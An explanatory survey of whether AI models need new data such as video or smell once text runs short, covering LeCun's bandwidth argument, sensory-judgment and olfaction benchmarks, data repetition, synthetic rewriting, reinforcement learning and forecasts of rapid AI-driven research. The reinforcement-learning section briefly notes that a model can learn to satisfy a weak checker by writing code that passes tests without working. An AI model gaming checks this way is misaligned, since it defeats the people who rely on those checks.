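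The 72-megabyte figure shouldn't carry too much weight, though, because the rate of 10 bits a second describes what people can deliberately perceive, remember or do, and a child may also learn from sights it never notices. Zheng and Meister answer this objection with an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The stripes reduced the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and their brains partly rewired to match. Learning that new range perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The calculation is sound, but it covers one very simple feature of the visual world. Learning to recognise a face, or to guess which way a pile of plates will fall, could take far more, and the experiment doesn't show how much. Xie and Alanwar also report an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit doesn't apply to the unconscious control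 of movement, where most of a person's information processing takes place.

A better reply on LeCun's behalf is that redundancy helps a model learn. The Next Web reports that he concedes a child's visual data is redundant but regards it as dense with information about how the world works. Self-supervised learning, the label-free prediction used in pretraining, needs data whose parts are related, because a stream with all its redundancy removed looks like noise and can't be predicted. Liang notes that researchers commonly use the overlap between two views of the same thing as a training signal. The similarity of consecutive video frames is therefore not enough reason to dismiss video, since a model could learn that objects persist by seeing them change slightly from one frame to the next.

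It is less clear whether models can learn this efficiently. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun admits that self-supervised learning "from video is much harder than from text". A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next video frame. When a camera pans across a room, no model can predict what painting will come into view, and a model that tries to predict every pixel produces a blurry image.

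LeCun's solution is a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). One part turns the video into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable detail, and another predicts how that description will change. This may well be the right way to learn from video, but it discards most of the bytes that made the comparison with text so striking.

An experiment in *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* suggests that the volume of data isn't the main obstacle. A video version of JEPA, trained on footage from a child's point of view, performed comparably to leading models with only 0.01% as much data. The leading models still fall short of people on tests of intuitive physics. If ten thousand times as much video makes so little difference, more video alone is unlikely to close the gap.

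Enthusiasts for video also disagree about whether it would help with text. The blog post *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, by alexiglad, predicts that the strongest systems will learn mainly from video and audio, which line up because a slamming door makes its noise as it shuts. But the post says training on images has not improved reasoning in text "at all", and has often made it worse. That claim is too sweeping, since Liang cites language models that improved by learning to connect words with pictures. Still, the post shows that someone can favour training on sensory data without expecting it to replace the missing text.

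### Eyes and noses

Even if bytes were the right measure, they would give little support to the case for smell. Xie and Alanwar reproduce 1980s estimates of each sense's capacity. The figures are accurate to about a factor of ten, and nobody has produced a modern replacement for the touch estimate. The table applies these estimates to LeCun's 16,000 hours and his original 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text.

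| Sense | Bits per second | Bytes in 16,000 hours | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 10,000,000 | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 3.6 times as much |
| Touch | 1,000,000 | 7.2 × 10¹² | about a third |
| Hearing | 100,000 | 7.2 × 10¹¹ | about 1/28 |
| Smell | 100,000 | 7.2 × 10¹¹ | about 1/28 |
| Taste | 1,000 | 7.2 × 10⁹ | about 1/2,800 |

Vision is the only sense that delivers more data than a language model reads as text. By age four, a child's nose has delivered about a hundredth as much data as its eyes, and far less than a language model reads. The bandwidth argument therefore supports spending additional money on cameras rather than on sensors for smell or other senses.

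An electronic nose could sample more often than a human nose, detect molecules that people can't smell, and run in a million places at once. That is an argument for building sensors, but a child's experience no longer supports it, because a child learns with a human nose.

The table also gives a reason not to rank senses by bandwidth. Hearing carries speech and music with the same estimated capacity as smell. Xie and Alanwar note that speech conveys only about 39 bits a second, less than any of the senses listed, yet language has been the most productive training material so far. Smell's low bandwidth therefore doesn't rule it out. Its value depends on what the readings contain, which LeCun's calculation can't measure.

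### What each version argues and what it assumes

Of the four conditions for a new modality, new content gets the most argument in all three versions of the view. They claim that smells, textures and moving objects include things nobody has written down. They differ on the other conditions. Osmo infers from the abundance of air that there is a large stock of smell data, and offers its odour map as evidence that models can learn from smell, but it assumes transfer. Liang asserts that sensor data is plentiful, and treats learnable form and transfer as research problems.

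LeCun argues that vision offers a large stock of data, and he has spent more than a decade trying to put video into a form that models can learn from. His case that this learning would transfer to other tasks rests on an analogy with children, who understand the physical world before they can read, and animals, which understand it without ever reading. The analogy makes it plausible that a model could learn physics by watching, but it doesn't establish that the model would then be better at law or programming. Nobody has offered a comparable analogy for smell.

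## The view that text already carries most of what the senses would teach

If people have already written down most of what they see, touch and smell, raw sensor readings would add little to a model trained on all that text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text, and ask how much a reader could recover of the way they perceived the world.

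There is reason to expect text to carry much of what the senses would teach. A model predicts the next word in a story about week-old milk better if it has learned that old milk smells sour. Recipes, perfume reviews and chemistry textbooks all help it learn such facts. Language models lack sensorimotor grounding, the link between words and things that people get from sensing and acting. *Language writ large* suggests that constraints inherent in human language at scale may still partly explain why their writing is coherent.

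This view can be right even if text leaves some things out. A supporter can accept that no book conveys the exact smell of a particular cellar and still argue that knowing it would help a model only with tasks involving cellars.

### People who lack a sense

A child born blind never receives the visual data in LeCun's calculation. Sight accounts for about 89% of the bytes that reach a child through the five senses, according to estimates of sensory capacity that Xie and Alanwar reproduce. Yet blind people become lawyers, mathematicians and programmers. If general reasoning depended on the volume of sensory data, blindness should impair it far more than it does.

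Blind people also know a good deal about sight itself. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no vision represent and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), supports this point with studies including *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Bedny and colleagues, 2021) and *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2020). Blind people can't have learned about colour by looking, so language is the most likely source.

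For smell, the matching case is congenital anosmia, being born without a sense of smell. People who have it can miss a gas leak or eat spoiled food, but nobody supposes it makes them worse at arithmetic or drafting contracts. This is an everyday observation rather than an experimental result, but if smell contributed much to general reasoning, somebody would probably have noticed.

Evidence from people who lack a sense applies only imperfectly to machines. A person without smell still has sight, hearing, touch and a body, and a blind person can learn the shape of a cup by holding it. These cases show that people can do without one sense when they have the others, but a model trained only on text has no senses at all. People are also born with brains that evolved in animals that could see and smell, while a model usually starts pretraining with random parameters.

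Blind people show that sight isn't necessary for reasoning, but it could still be useful. Their example therefore can't settle whether developers who are short of text would benefit from adding another kind of data.

Learning about the senses from language alone also takes a lot of text. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was trained on text that would take a person 20,000 years to read. They conclude that language alone may be enough, given unlimited text, but is an inefficient way to learn such things. This inefficiency matters more if text is in short supply.

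### What models recover from text

Marjieh and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by giving them written descriptions of two stimuli, such as the codes web pages use for two colours, and asking them to rate the similarity between 0 and 1. Each prompt included three examples with human ratings. They averaged ten model ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with people's judgements. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

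| Modality | What people compared | Best correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The models rated tones exactly one octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do, and GPT-4's colour ratings could be arranged into the familiar colour wheel. Memorised data can't explain the pitch result, because the researchers collected the human ratings themselves. When they shifted the tones slightly, so that the frequencies no longer matched standard notes, GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.95.

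The results were weakest for timbre and taste. Part of the shortfall may come from the human data, since people don't fully agree with one another. For consonants, the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.63, so GPT-4's 0.57 is close to the best score available. There is no such figure for taste or timbre.

Four of the six modalities are kinds of hearing, so the set covers only three senses, and smell is not one of them. The best results also come from perceptions that people have long described with numbers. Frequency and decibels give a model a scale to reason with, and the web is full of colour codes, but smell has no comparable scale. GPT-4 did worse at naming colours when the researchers replaced web codes with coordinate systems that scientists use, which suggests that its knowledge depends partly on how people have written colours down.

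For colour, the researchers also tested whether GPT-4 did better when it could see the colours. It scored 0.77 from images, 0.79 from the colours' names and 0.84 from their codes. The image test was at a slight disadvantage because it came without example ratings, but the results give no sign that relying on text limited the model.

Xu and colleagues used a different task and got a less favourable result. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 English words and compared the ratings with large surveys of people. Some questions were about abstract features, such as how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. Others were about how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body. A typical question is how much people experience "flower" by smelling, on a scale from 0 to 5.

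The models agreed with people most on the abstract features. In the 2023 version, the median correlations on those features were 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4, compared with 0.35 and 0.57 on sensory and motor features together. The 2025 paper compares each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on abstract features, the researchers found no evidence that the model did worse than a person. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons on sensory features and 2 of 20 on motor features.

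The next table gives the shortfall for three of the senses in standard deviations. Zero means the model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another, and a higher number is worse.

| Model | Trained on images | Sight | Smell | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 1.44 | 2.26 | 2.79 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | −0.47 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| PaLM | No | 2.10 | 4.85 | 5.46 |
| Gemini | Yes | 1.79 | 4.22 | 5.03 |

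Taste and smell had the largest gaps of any sense for every model except GPT-4. GPT-4 had closed almost all of the gap in taste and most of it in smell, even though it had never tasted or smelled anything. But matching a person is easier than it sounds, because a model's answer is something like an average of many people's opinions, and an average usually agrees with individuals better than they agree with one another.

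The models trained on images did better than their text-only counterparts, especially on features that people associate with sight. The degree to which a feature was visual explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that visual training helped, but they acknowledge that its effect is hard to isolate because the developers disclose so little. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. Images also don't obviously explain its improvement on taste, since people's ratings for taste and sight are almost uncorrelated. DeepSeek-V3, which trained on text alone, performed comparably to GPT-4 in a supplementary test, so better training on text is a serious alternative explanation.

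All four models are now outdated, but newer models still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, using 21 frontier and open models instead. It found a large and consistent gap in how models and people ground abstract concepts. This counts against the simple view that text teaches abstract concepts well and fails only on physical ones. It also suggests that the result depends a lot on whether a model fills in a rating scale or answers freely.

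### Closing the gap without a sensor

Training on human ratings, without sensory data, can bring a language model's sensory judgments closer to people's. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (gave the finished model a little extra training) on people's ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense and action. The English training set held 2,358 concepts. Agreement with people on how concepts relate to one another rose from 0.19 to 0.72. This counts against the view that text lacks sensory knowledge, since on that view only sensory data should supply it.

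The improvement carried over between languages. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on English words. It also improved on movement, although its training ratings covered only the senses. This suggests that the model had already learned much of the relevant material from text but needed further training to use it.

However, a version trained on questions and answers instead of ratings improved little when it had to give ratings, so the successful versions may have learned mostly how people use a particular scale. Smell and taste also improved the least. The correlation for taste rose from 0.36 to only 0.56, the lowest final score of the 11 senses and actions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the ratings, most of which are near zero for both senses because few words have much to do with smelling or tasting.

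Even so, if a few thousand typed ratings can mostly close a gap, that gap is a weak reason to build sensors. The case for sensors is stronger for smell, where the ratings helped less.

### Direct tests on smell

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of what language models know about smell. It has 1,010 questions in eight categories, with answers from published smell research. The models receive only text, so the benchmark measures how much of the science of smell they have learned by reading.

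Across 21 model set-ups, the best overall score was 64.4%, from Claude Opus 4.6. That average hides a wide spread:

- The best models were right 92% of the time on whether a molecule has any smell.
- On choosing a molecule's main descriptor from four options, the top score was 80%.
- On identifying a food from a list of its airborne molecules, again with four options, three models reached 80%, though there were only 30 questions.
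- On judging how similar two mixtures smell, with four possible answers, the top score was 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 26%, about what guessing would achieve.

Models tended to rate two mixtures as smelling alike if they shared molecules. Their accuracy on similar mixtures reached about 85% when the mixtures had many molecules in common and fell almost to zero when they had few. But people often find that two mixtures smell alike even when they share no molecules. Such similarities are hard to work out from a list of ingredients, and few people outside a laboratory would have written down an example.

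No model gained more than about two percentage points from a larger reasoning budget, which is what one would expect if the models lack information. Specialised systems trained on molecules and human smell ratings do much better. Makri and colleagues report that one such system's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with people's judgements of mixtures, while the best language models reached about 0.35 on a different set of mixtures. So smell has learnable regularities that general reading hasn't taught these models.

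Makri and colleagues also asked every question twice, once with the molecule's ordinary name and once with a string of characters encoding its structure. All 21 set-ups did better with names, by about seven points on average. The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on associations between words. A model that has read that vanillin smells of vanilla can answer without knowing any chemistry. The difference was much smaller for some of the strongest models, which may reason better about structure or recognise the molecule from its string.

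A newer study allows a rough comparison with the other senses. Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026), in *Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions*, had GPT-4o-mini describe 160 odorants, turned each description into a list of numbers and measured how far apart the odorants were. These distances correlated at 0.345 with distances based on a human panel's ratings from 1985. Asking the model directly for similarity scores gave 0.332. Both figures are below the weakest result in Marjieh and colleagues' study, 0.42 for timbre. That ranks smell last, as one would expect, but the ranking is only suggestive because GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and the two studies used different methods.

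The models' errors may be due to the language people use for smells as much as to the models themselves. Makri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, Sniff AI, in which people smelled a scent and described it, and a language model tried to identify the scent from their words. It succeeded 27.5% of the time. People's descriptions may not have contained enough information to identify the scent.

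English has particularly few words for odours, and its speakers seldom discuss them and find them hard to name. Majid points out in *Human Olfaction at the Intersection of Language, Culture, and Biology* that many other languages have sizeable smell vocabularies, so text in those languages might hold knowledge about smell that English text lacks. Makri and colleagues found some support for this when they translated one task into 21 languages. Pooling a model's answers across all the languages gave better results than pooling them within any one language family. However, pooling more answers usually helps, so repeating the question in English might have produced part of the same gain.

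English does convey the broad layout of smells. *AromaGen* (2026) describes work by Hörberg and colleagues, who mapped English smell words from ordinary text and found a coherent structure organised mainly by pleasantness and edibility. A model can learn from this that rotten fish smells unlike fresh bread, but it may not learn to tell apart two perfumes that both smell "floral".

### Do different kinds of data lead to the same place?

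In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which gives a more theoretical reason to think that text and the senses teach similar things. According to the hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve, whatever kind of data they learned from. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, images and text are both projections of one underlying reality, and better models of either get closer to that reality.

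A representation is the list of numbers a model computes internally for a given input. Inputs the model treats as alike get similar lists. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers take captioned images, find each image's nearest neighbours in the vision model, and check whether the captions of those neighbours are also close to the image's own caption in the language model. The two models' representations agree to the extent that the neighbours match, as when both models place a beagle near a poodle and far from a tractor. The hypothesis predicts that this overlap will grow as models improve.

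If the hypothesis holds, data from a new sense such as smell would transfer because of the shared structure, but that structure would also make the data redundant, since text alone would eventually lead to the same representation.

Even if sensory data repeats much of what text contains, it might still help a developer who is short of data. A limited amount of text gives a model an incomplete picture of the world, and new senses could help fill in that picture by adding evidence about things the text already describes.

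The evidence for the hypothesis has also weakened. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the original comparison used only 1,024 pairs of texts and images. In such a small set, an image's nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, so two models can agree without sharing any fine detail. With more images, the agreement collapses unless the number of neighbours counted as "nearest" grows in proportion, for example from ten out of 1,024 to nearly 10,000 out of a million. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced fine-grained agreement.

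Larger models can also get higher similarity scores for statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by working out what scores chance alone would produce. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend largely vanished for several measures of overall similarity but remained for measures based on neighbours. Models increasingly agreed on which items belong close together but not on how far apart they are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the apparent convergence may partly reflect spurious correlation. The remaining agreement on neighbours suggests that some of the convergence is real.

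Text and images therefore appear to share a coarse structure, and people have long captioned pictures. Smell readings have hardly any captions, so it would be surprising if text captured their fine detail when it doesn't capture that of images.

### Missing knowledge and better reasoning

Text does not carry most of what smell would teach. Models have learned which molecules have a smell and roughly what they smell of, but they do little better than guessing on mixtures. Osmo and Liang are right that electronic noses could supply something new.

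Evidence that text lacks some sensory information does not show that supplying it would improve a model's reasoning. Marjieh and colleagues measured agreement about colours and sounds, Xu and colleagues measured agreement about words, and Makri and colleagues asked about odours. None of them tested whether a model that improves on these measures also gets better at mathematics, planning or anything else outside the senses.

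The comparison with people suggests what to expect from new senses. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, notes that sight seems to dominate the human senses, followed by hearing, with smell and taste comparatively neglected. It raises the possibility that some senses add nothing meaningful to people's knowledge of concepts beyond what language and sight provide. The commentary leaves this question open and proposes building models of individual senses, including smell, to see which ones help predict human ratings.

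Even a positive answer would apply only to concepts, leaving open whether smell data improves reasoning. To test reasoning, a developer would have to train two models on the same text, give one of them smell data as well, and compare them on tasks unrelated to smell. The models that did so badly on mixtures were among the best available at programming and mathematics when Makri and colleagues tested them. They had evidently reached that level without knowing how mixtures smell, though smell data might have made them better still.

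## The view that models can progress without new kinds of recorded data

On the fourth view, models can keep improving without smell data after fresh text runs short, by learning more from the text they already have and from their own attempts at tasks. The limit that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law sets for a fixed stock of text applies only to models that train on each text at most once and learn only by predicting the next token. Other training methods have different scaling constants, so the same stock of text can produce a better model.

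Developers can repeat the text, have a model rewrite it, or set the model tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Reading the same text again

Epoch AI's allowance for repeated text comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which describes experiments on more than 400 models, some trained for hundreds of passes over the same data. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained on a single pass over 178 billion different tokens.

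They summarised the results in a formula:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a fitted constant, about 15, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is small, the effective data is almost U × (1 + R), so a repeat adds nearly as much as new text. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and the effective data levels off at U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the original text.

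| Passes over the text | Worth, in passes over fresh text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 |

If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, sixteen times as much data would be enough for a little over three years, and four passes over the same data would be enough for about a year and a half.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried filling the gap with Python code. Mixing it into the training text doubled the effective tokens, even for tasks in ordinary language. This gives some hope of replacing missing text with other kinds of data, but code is much closer to text than a sensor reading is, because people write it and fill it with English names and comments.

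The repetition formula is now mostly of historical interest, because it assumes that repeated data can become useless but never harmful. A model trained too many times on the same text overfits, memorising details of that text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Some of the 2023 runs overfitted, including those with 44 passes, and the formula underestimates their loss.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a separate term for overfitting. In its simplest version, their law is:

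L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Here repeated tokens count in full as data, but the last term adds a penalty for them, which is larger for large models and small datasets. P is a fitted constant. The change affects which model a developer should train. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, the best choice under the 2023 formula is a model with 950 million parameters, trained for seven passes over the data. Under a fuller version of the new law, it is a model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model had a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error), 17.7 compared with 19.3.

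Repeated text was also worth less in the latest measurements. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, calculated how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. But the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 passes. In about a quarter of the runs where the comparison was possible, repetition produced a worse model than a single pass over the same text.

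The best number of passes over the data also depends on model size. With a billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It barely changed when the unique text grew along with the model. A developer whose models keep growing while the internet doesn't should therefore expect to get less from repetition over time.

### Getting more from each pass

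All these limits depend on how the developer trains the model, and the usual settings are poorly suited to repeated data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing. They raised weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Larger models then kept improving instead of overfitting. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). They estimated that the standard recipe of repeating data and adding parameters would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two methods combined. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing, but a single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the gain.

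Lovelace and colleagues' law helps explain the result. In their experiments, strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Sparse training uses only some of a model's possible connections at a time and keeps changing which ones. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the 2023 formula to such models. With half the connections switched off, R* rose from 4.4 to about 6.9, which raises the ceiling from 5.4 to 7.9 times the original text. The 4.4 for ordinary models is far below the 2023 figure of 15, so R* evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

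The largest claims about reusing text concern diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Different words are hidden on each pass, so the same sentence gives the model new words to predict. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated R* at about 500 for these models and found that training on the same text for up to 100 passes was almost as good as using fresh text. Their datasets were tiny, at 25 to 100 million tokens.

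Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a diffusion model on one billion tokens, repeated 480 times. It scored about 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. That is impressive for so little text, but far below Chinchilla's 67.6%. The same group's *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicts that a model of 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens about 1,100 times before it started to get worse. However, for the same amount of computing, a diffusion model that sees each text only once needs two to five times as much data as an ordinary model.

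Much of diffusion's advantage seems to come from comparing it with badly tuned ordinary models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the advantage at the usual weight decay, where diffusion had a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two are about level. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise traces the benefit mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models can match it with suitable regularisation (methods, such as weight decay, that discourage memorisation).

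Hiding words still helps an ordinary model that already has strong weight decay, but Xu and colleagues estimate that the gain is equivalent to having only about 1.3 times as much unique text. Other variations may add to this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had models predict text from right to left, or predict a token several places ahead, and found that combining kinds of variation lowered the loss further (*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026).

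Because these methods all reduce the same overfitting, their gains overlap and can't simply be multiplied together. Most of the experiments are also very small. Kim and colleagues' main experiment used 200 million tokens, a 75,000th of Llama 3's dataset, and their prediction that the advantage will persist with more text is an extrapolation. A developer with plenty of spare computing can probably get a few times more out of its text than the standard recipe does, but none of these papers demonstrates this at the size of a leading model.

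### Rewriting the text

A model can also learn from new versions of text it has already trained on. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a student model trains until it stops improving. A second model is then trained to rewrite the source documents, with rewards for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source, and covering what the student hasn't yet learned. The student trains on the new versions, and the cycle repeats. For students of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, this yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the original text.

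A rewriter can also add missing reasoning, because writers often state a conclusion without the steps that lead to it. *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that 890 is the largest positive whole number n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. A small model trained to predict this sentence can do little more than memorise "890". The missing steps are that dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900, and the largest possible n is 890. Wang and colleagues had a model write out such reasoning after each document, then trained new models on both.

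To simulate a shortage, they trained two models of 8 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens each, but limited the source text to 10 billion tokens. One model went through the plain text four times. The other went through it about once, and the rest of its training was on the written-out reasoning. The first model averaged 16.6 on five tests, and the second averaged 32.6. The second model scored 30.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 6.7 for the first. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it scored 70.3, compared with 53.6.

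Some of that difference may come from how the models presented their answers. The first model scored 12.8 on MMLU, well below random guessing, because the graders counted an answer as wrong if they couldn't extract it from the model's output. The second model was trained on a lot of text that works towards an answer, so it may simply have been better at stating one.

A larger doubt is that the extra knowledge may come from the model that wrote the reasoning. That model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a student that nominally learns from 10 billion tokens is also learning, second-hand, from thousands of times as many. A separate experiment by Wang and colleagues is evidence against copying as the whole explanation. They got better results on most tests when a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the reasoning than when a 7-billion-parameter model did. If students mainly absorbed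 what the writing model knew, the larger model should have produced the better results.

The same doubt applies to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama 3.1 to rewrite 200 million tokens of web text. With 32 rewrites of each document, the student did as well as if it had 1.48 times as much real text. A second method, which split each document and inserted reasoning between the pieces to make one very long document, raised this to 1.80 times. These gains are smaller than the 3.4 to 5.2 above, but Kim and colleagues compared their students with a model whose repetition and weight decay they had already tuned.

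Training on model-written text doesn't always help. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares over 1,000 models trained on different mixtures of web text and model-written text. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text. Textbooks that a model wrote from keywords were notably worse on their own, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

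Model collapse is the decline that can occur when models are trained on other models' output. A model tends to under-produce rare words, facts and styles, so the next model trains on fewer examples of them and produces fewer still. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a stronger theoretical version, in which even a small proportion of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving as its dataset grows. Kang and colleagues saw no such decline with rephrased text at the sizes they studied, so the risk seems to depend on how closely the new text follows human writing.

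Rewriting a document can make its implications explicit and add information from the model doing the rewriting, but it can't add an observation that is in neither the document nor the model. For example, a model could rewrite every perfume review on the web without learning which unfamiliar mixtures smell alike.

### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning can produce information that nobody has written down. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. For a programming task, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 50 attempts. The checker identifies the successful attempt, and the model learns from an example better than its usual work, even if no person has ever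 written a similar solution. As the model improves, it can solve harder problems, and the process can continue.

Checkable answers matter because a model that trains on all its own output, good and bad, mostly learns to do what it already does. A checker adds information about which attempts were right.

Training a model on its own checked attempts supplies information slowly, however. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, even if the attempt ran to thousands of tokens, whereas human text shows the correct next token at every position. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so it needs enough pretraining to succeed occasionally. It can also learn to satisfy a poor checker without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't otherwise work.

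David Silver and Richard Sutton, who research reinforcement learning, expect this kind of data to overtake human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

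Silver and Sutton extend the idea beyond mathematics. They suggest that a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a recipe assistant from whether people found a cake tasty. These are real consequences, so a model can't game them as easily as a reviewer's opinion of a recipe. But a proof checker can judge thousands of attempts in the time it takes to bake one cake, and a cake can turn out badly because of the oven rather than the recipe. The essay is persuasive about where new data could come from, but less so about how quickly it would arrive outside a computer.

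### Would a shortage stop progress or slow it?

Forethought examines whether data shortages could prevent a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and improve very quickly without needing many more chips. It concludes that shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

Forethought is least confident about the period before such an explosion, when AI is still catching up with human researchers. It thinks a lack of data might significantly delay this stage. The web has plenty of code but few examples of good research judgement, and what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer only weakly to other tasks. Developers may have to build practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

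After that stage, it argues, quantity matters much less. Better software gets the same ability from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. But developers now improve their data by drawing on human experts, which won't work once AI is better than the experts. AI systems will also invent techniques that no textbook or discussion forum covers, and they will be worse at using these than at using the old ones. Forethought expects these problems to lengthen each step of progress by a similar proportion, so later steps could still be shorter than earlier ones. It would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long.

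The argument is weakest in attributing past progress to software, because Forethought accepts that better data may account for a large part of the measured gains. If so, forecasts that extend the trend depend on a continued supply of better data, which will become harder to get. Forethought replies that AI can think for longer to produce better examples than it was given, and that setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. This is a good reply for programming and mathematics, but it is closer to speculation for research judgement, where a bad decision may take months to show.

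### Progress since the claim

AI has continued to improve quickly since Sutskever's talk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, in hours of a skilled person's work. It calls this the model's time horizon. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) finds that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, three months after the talk. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

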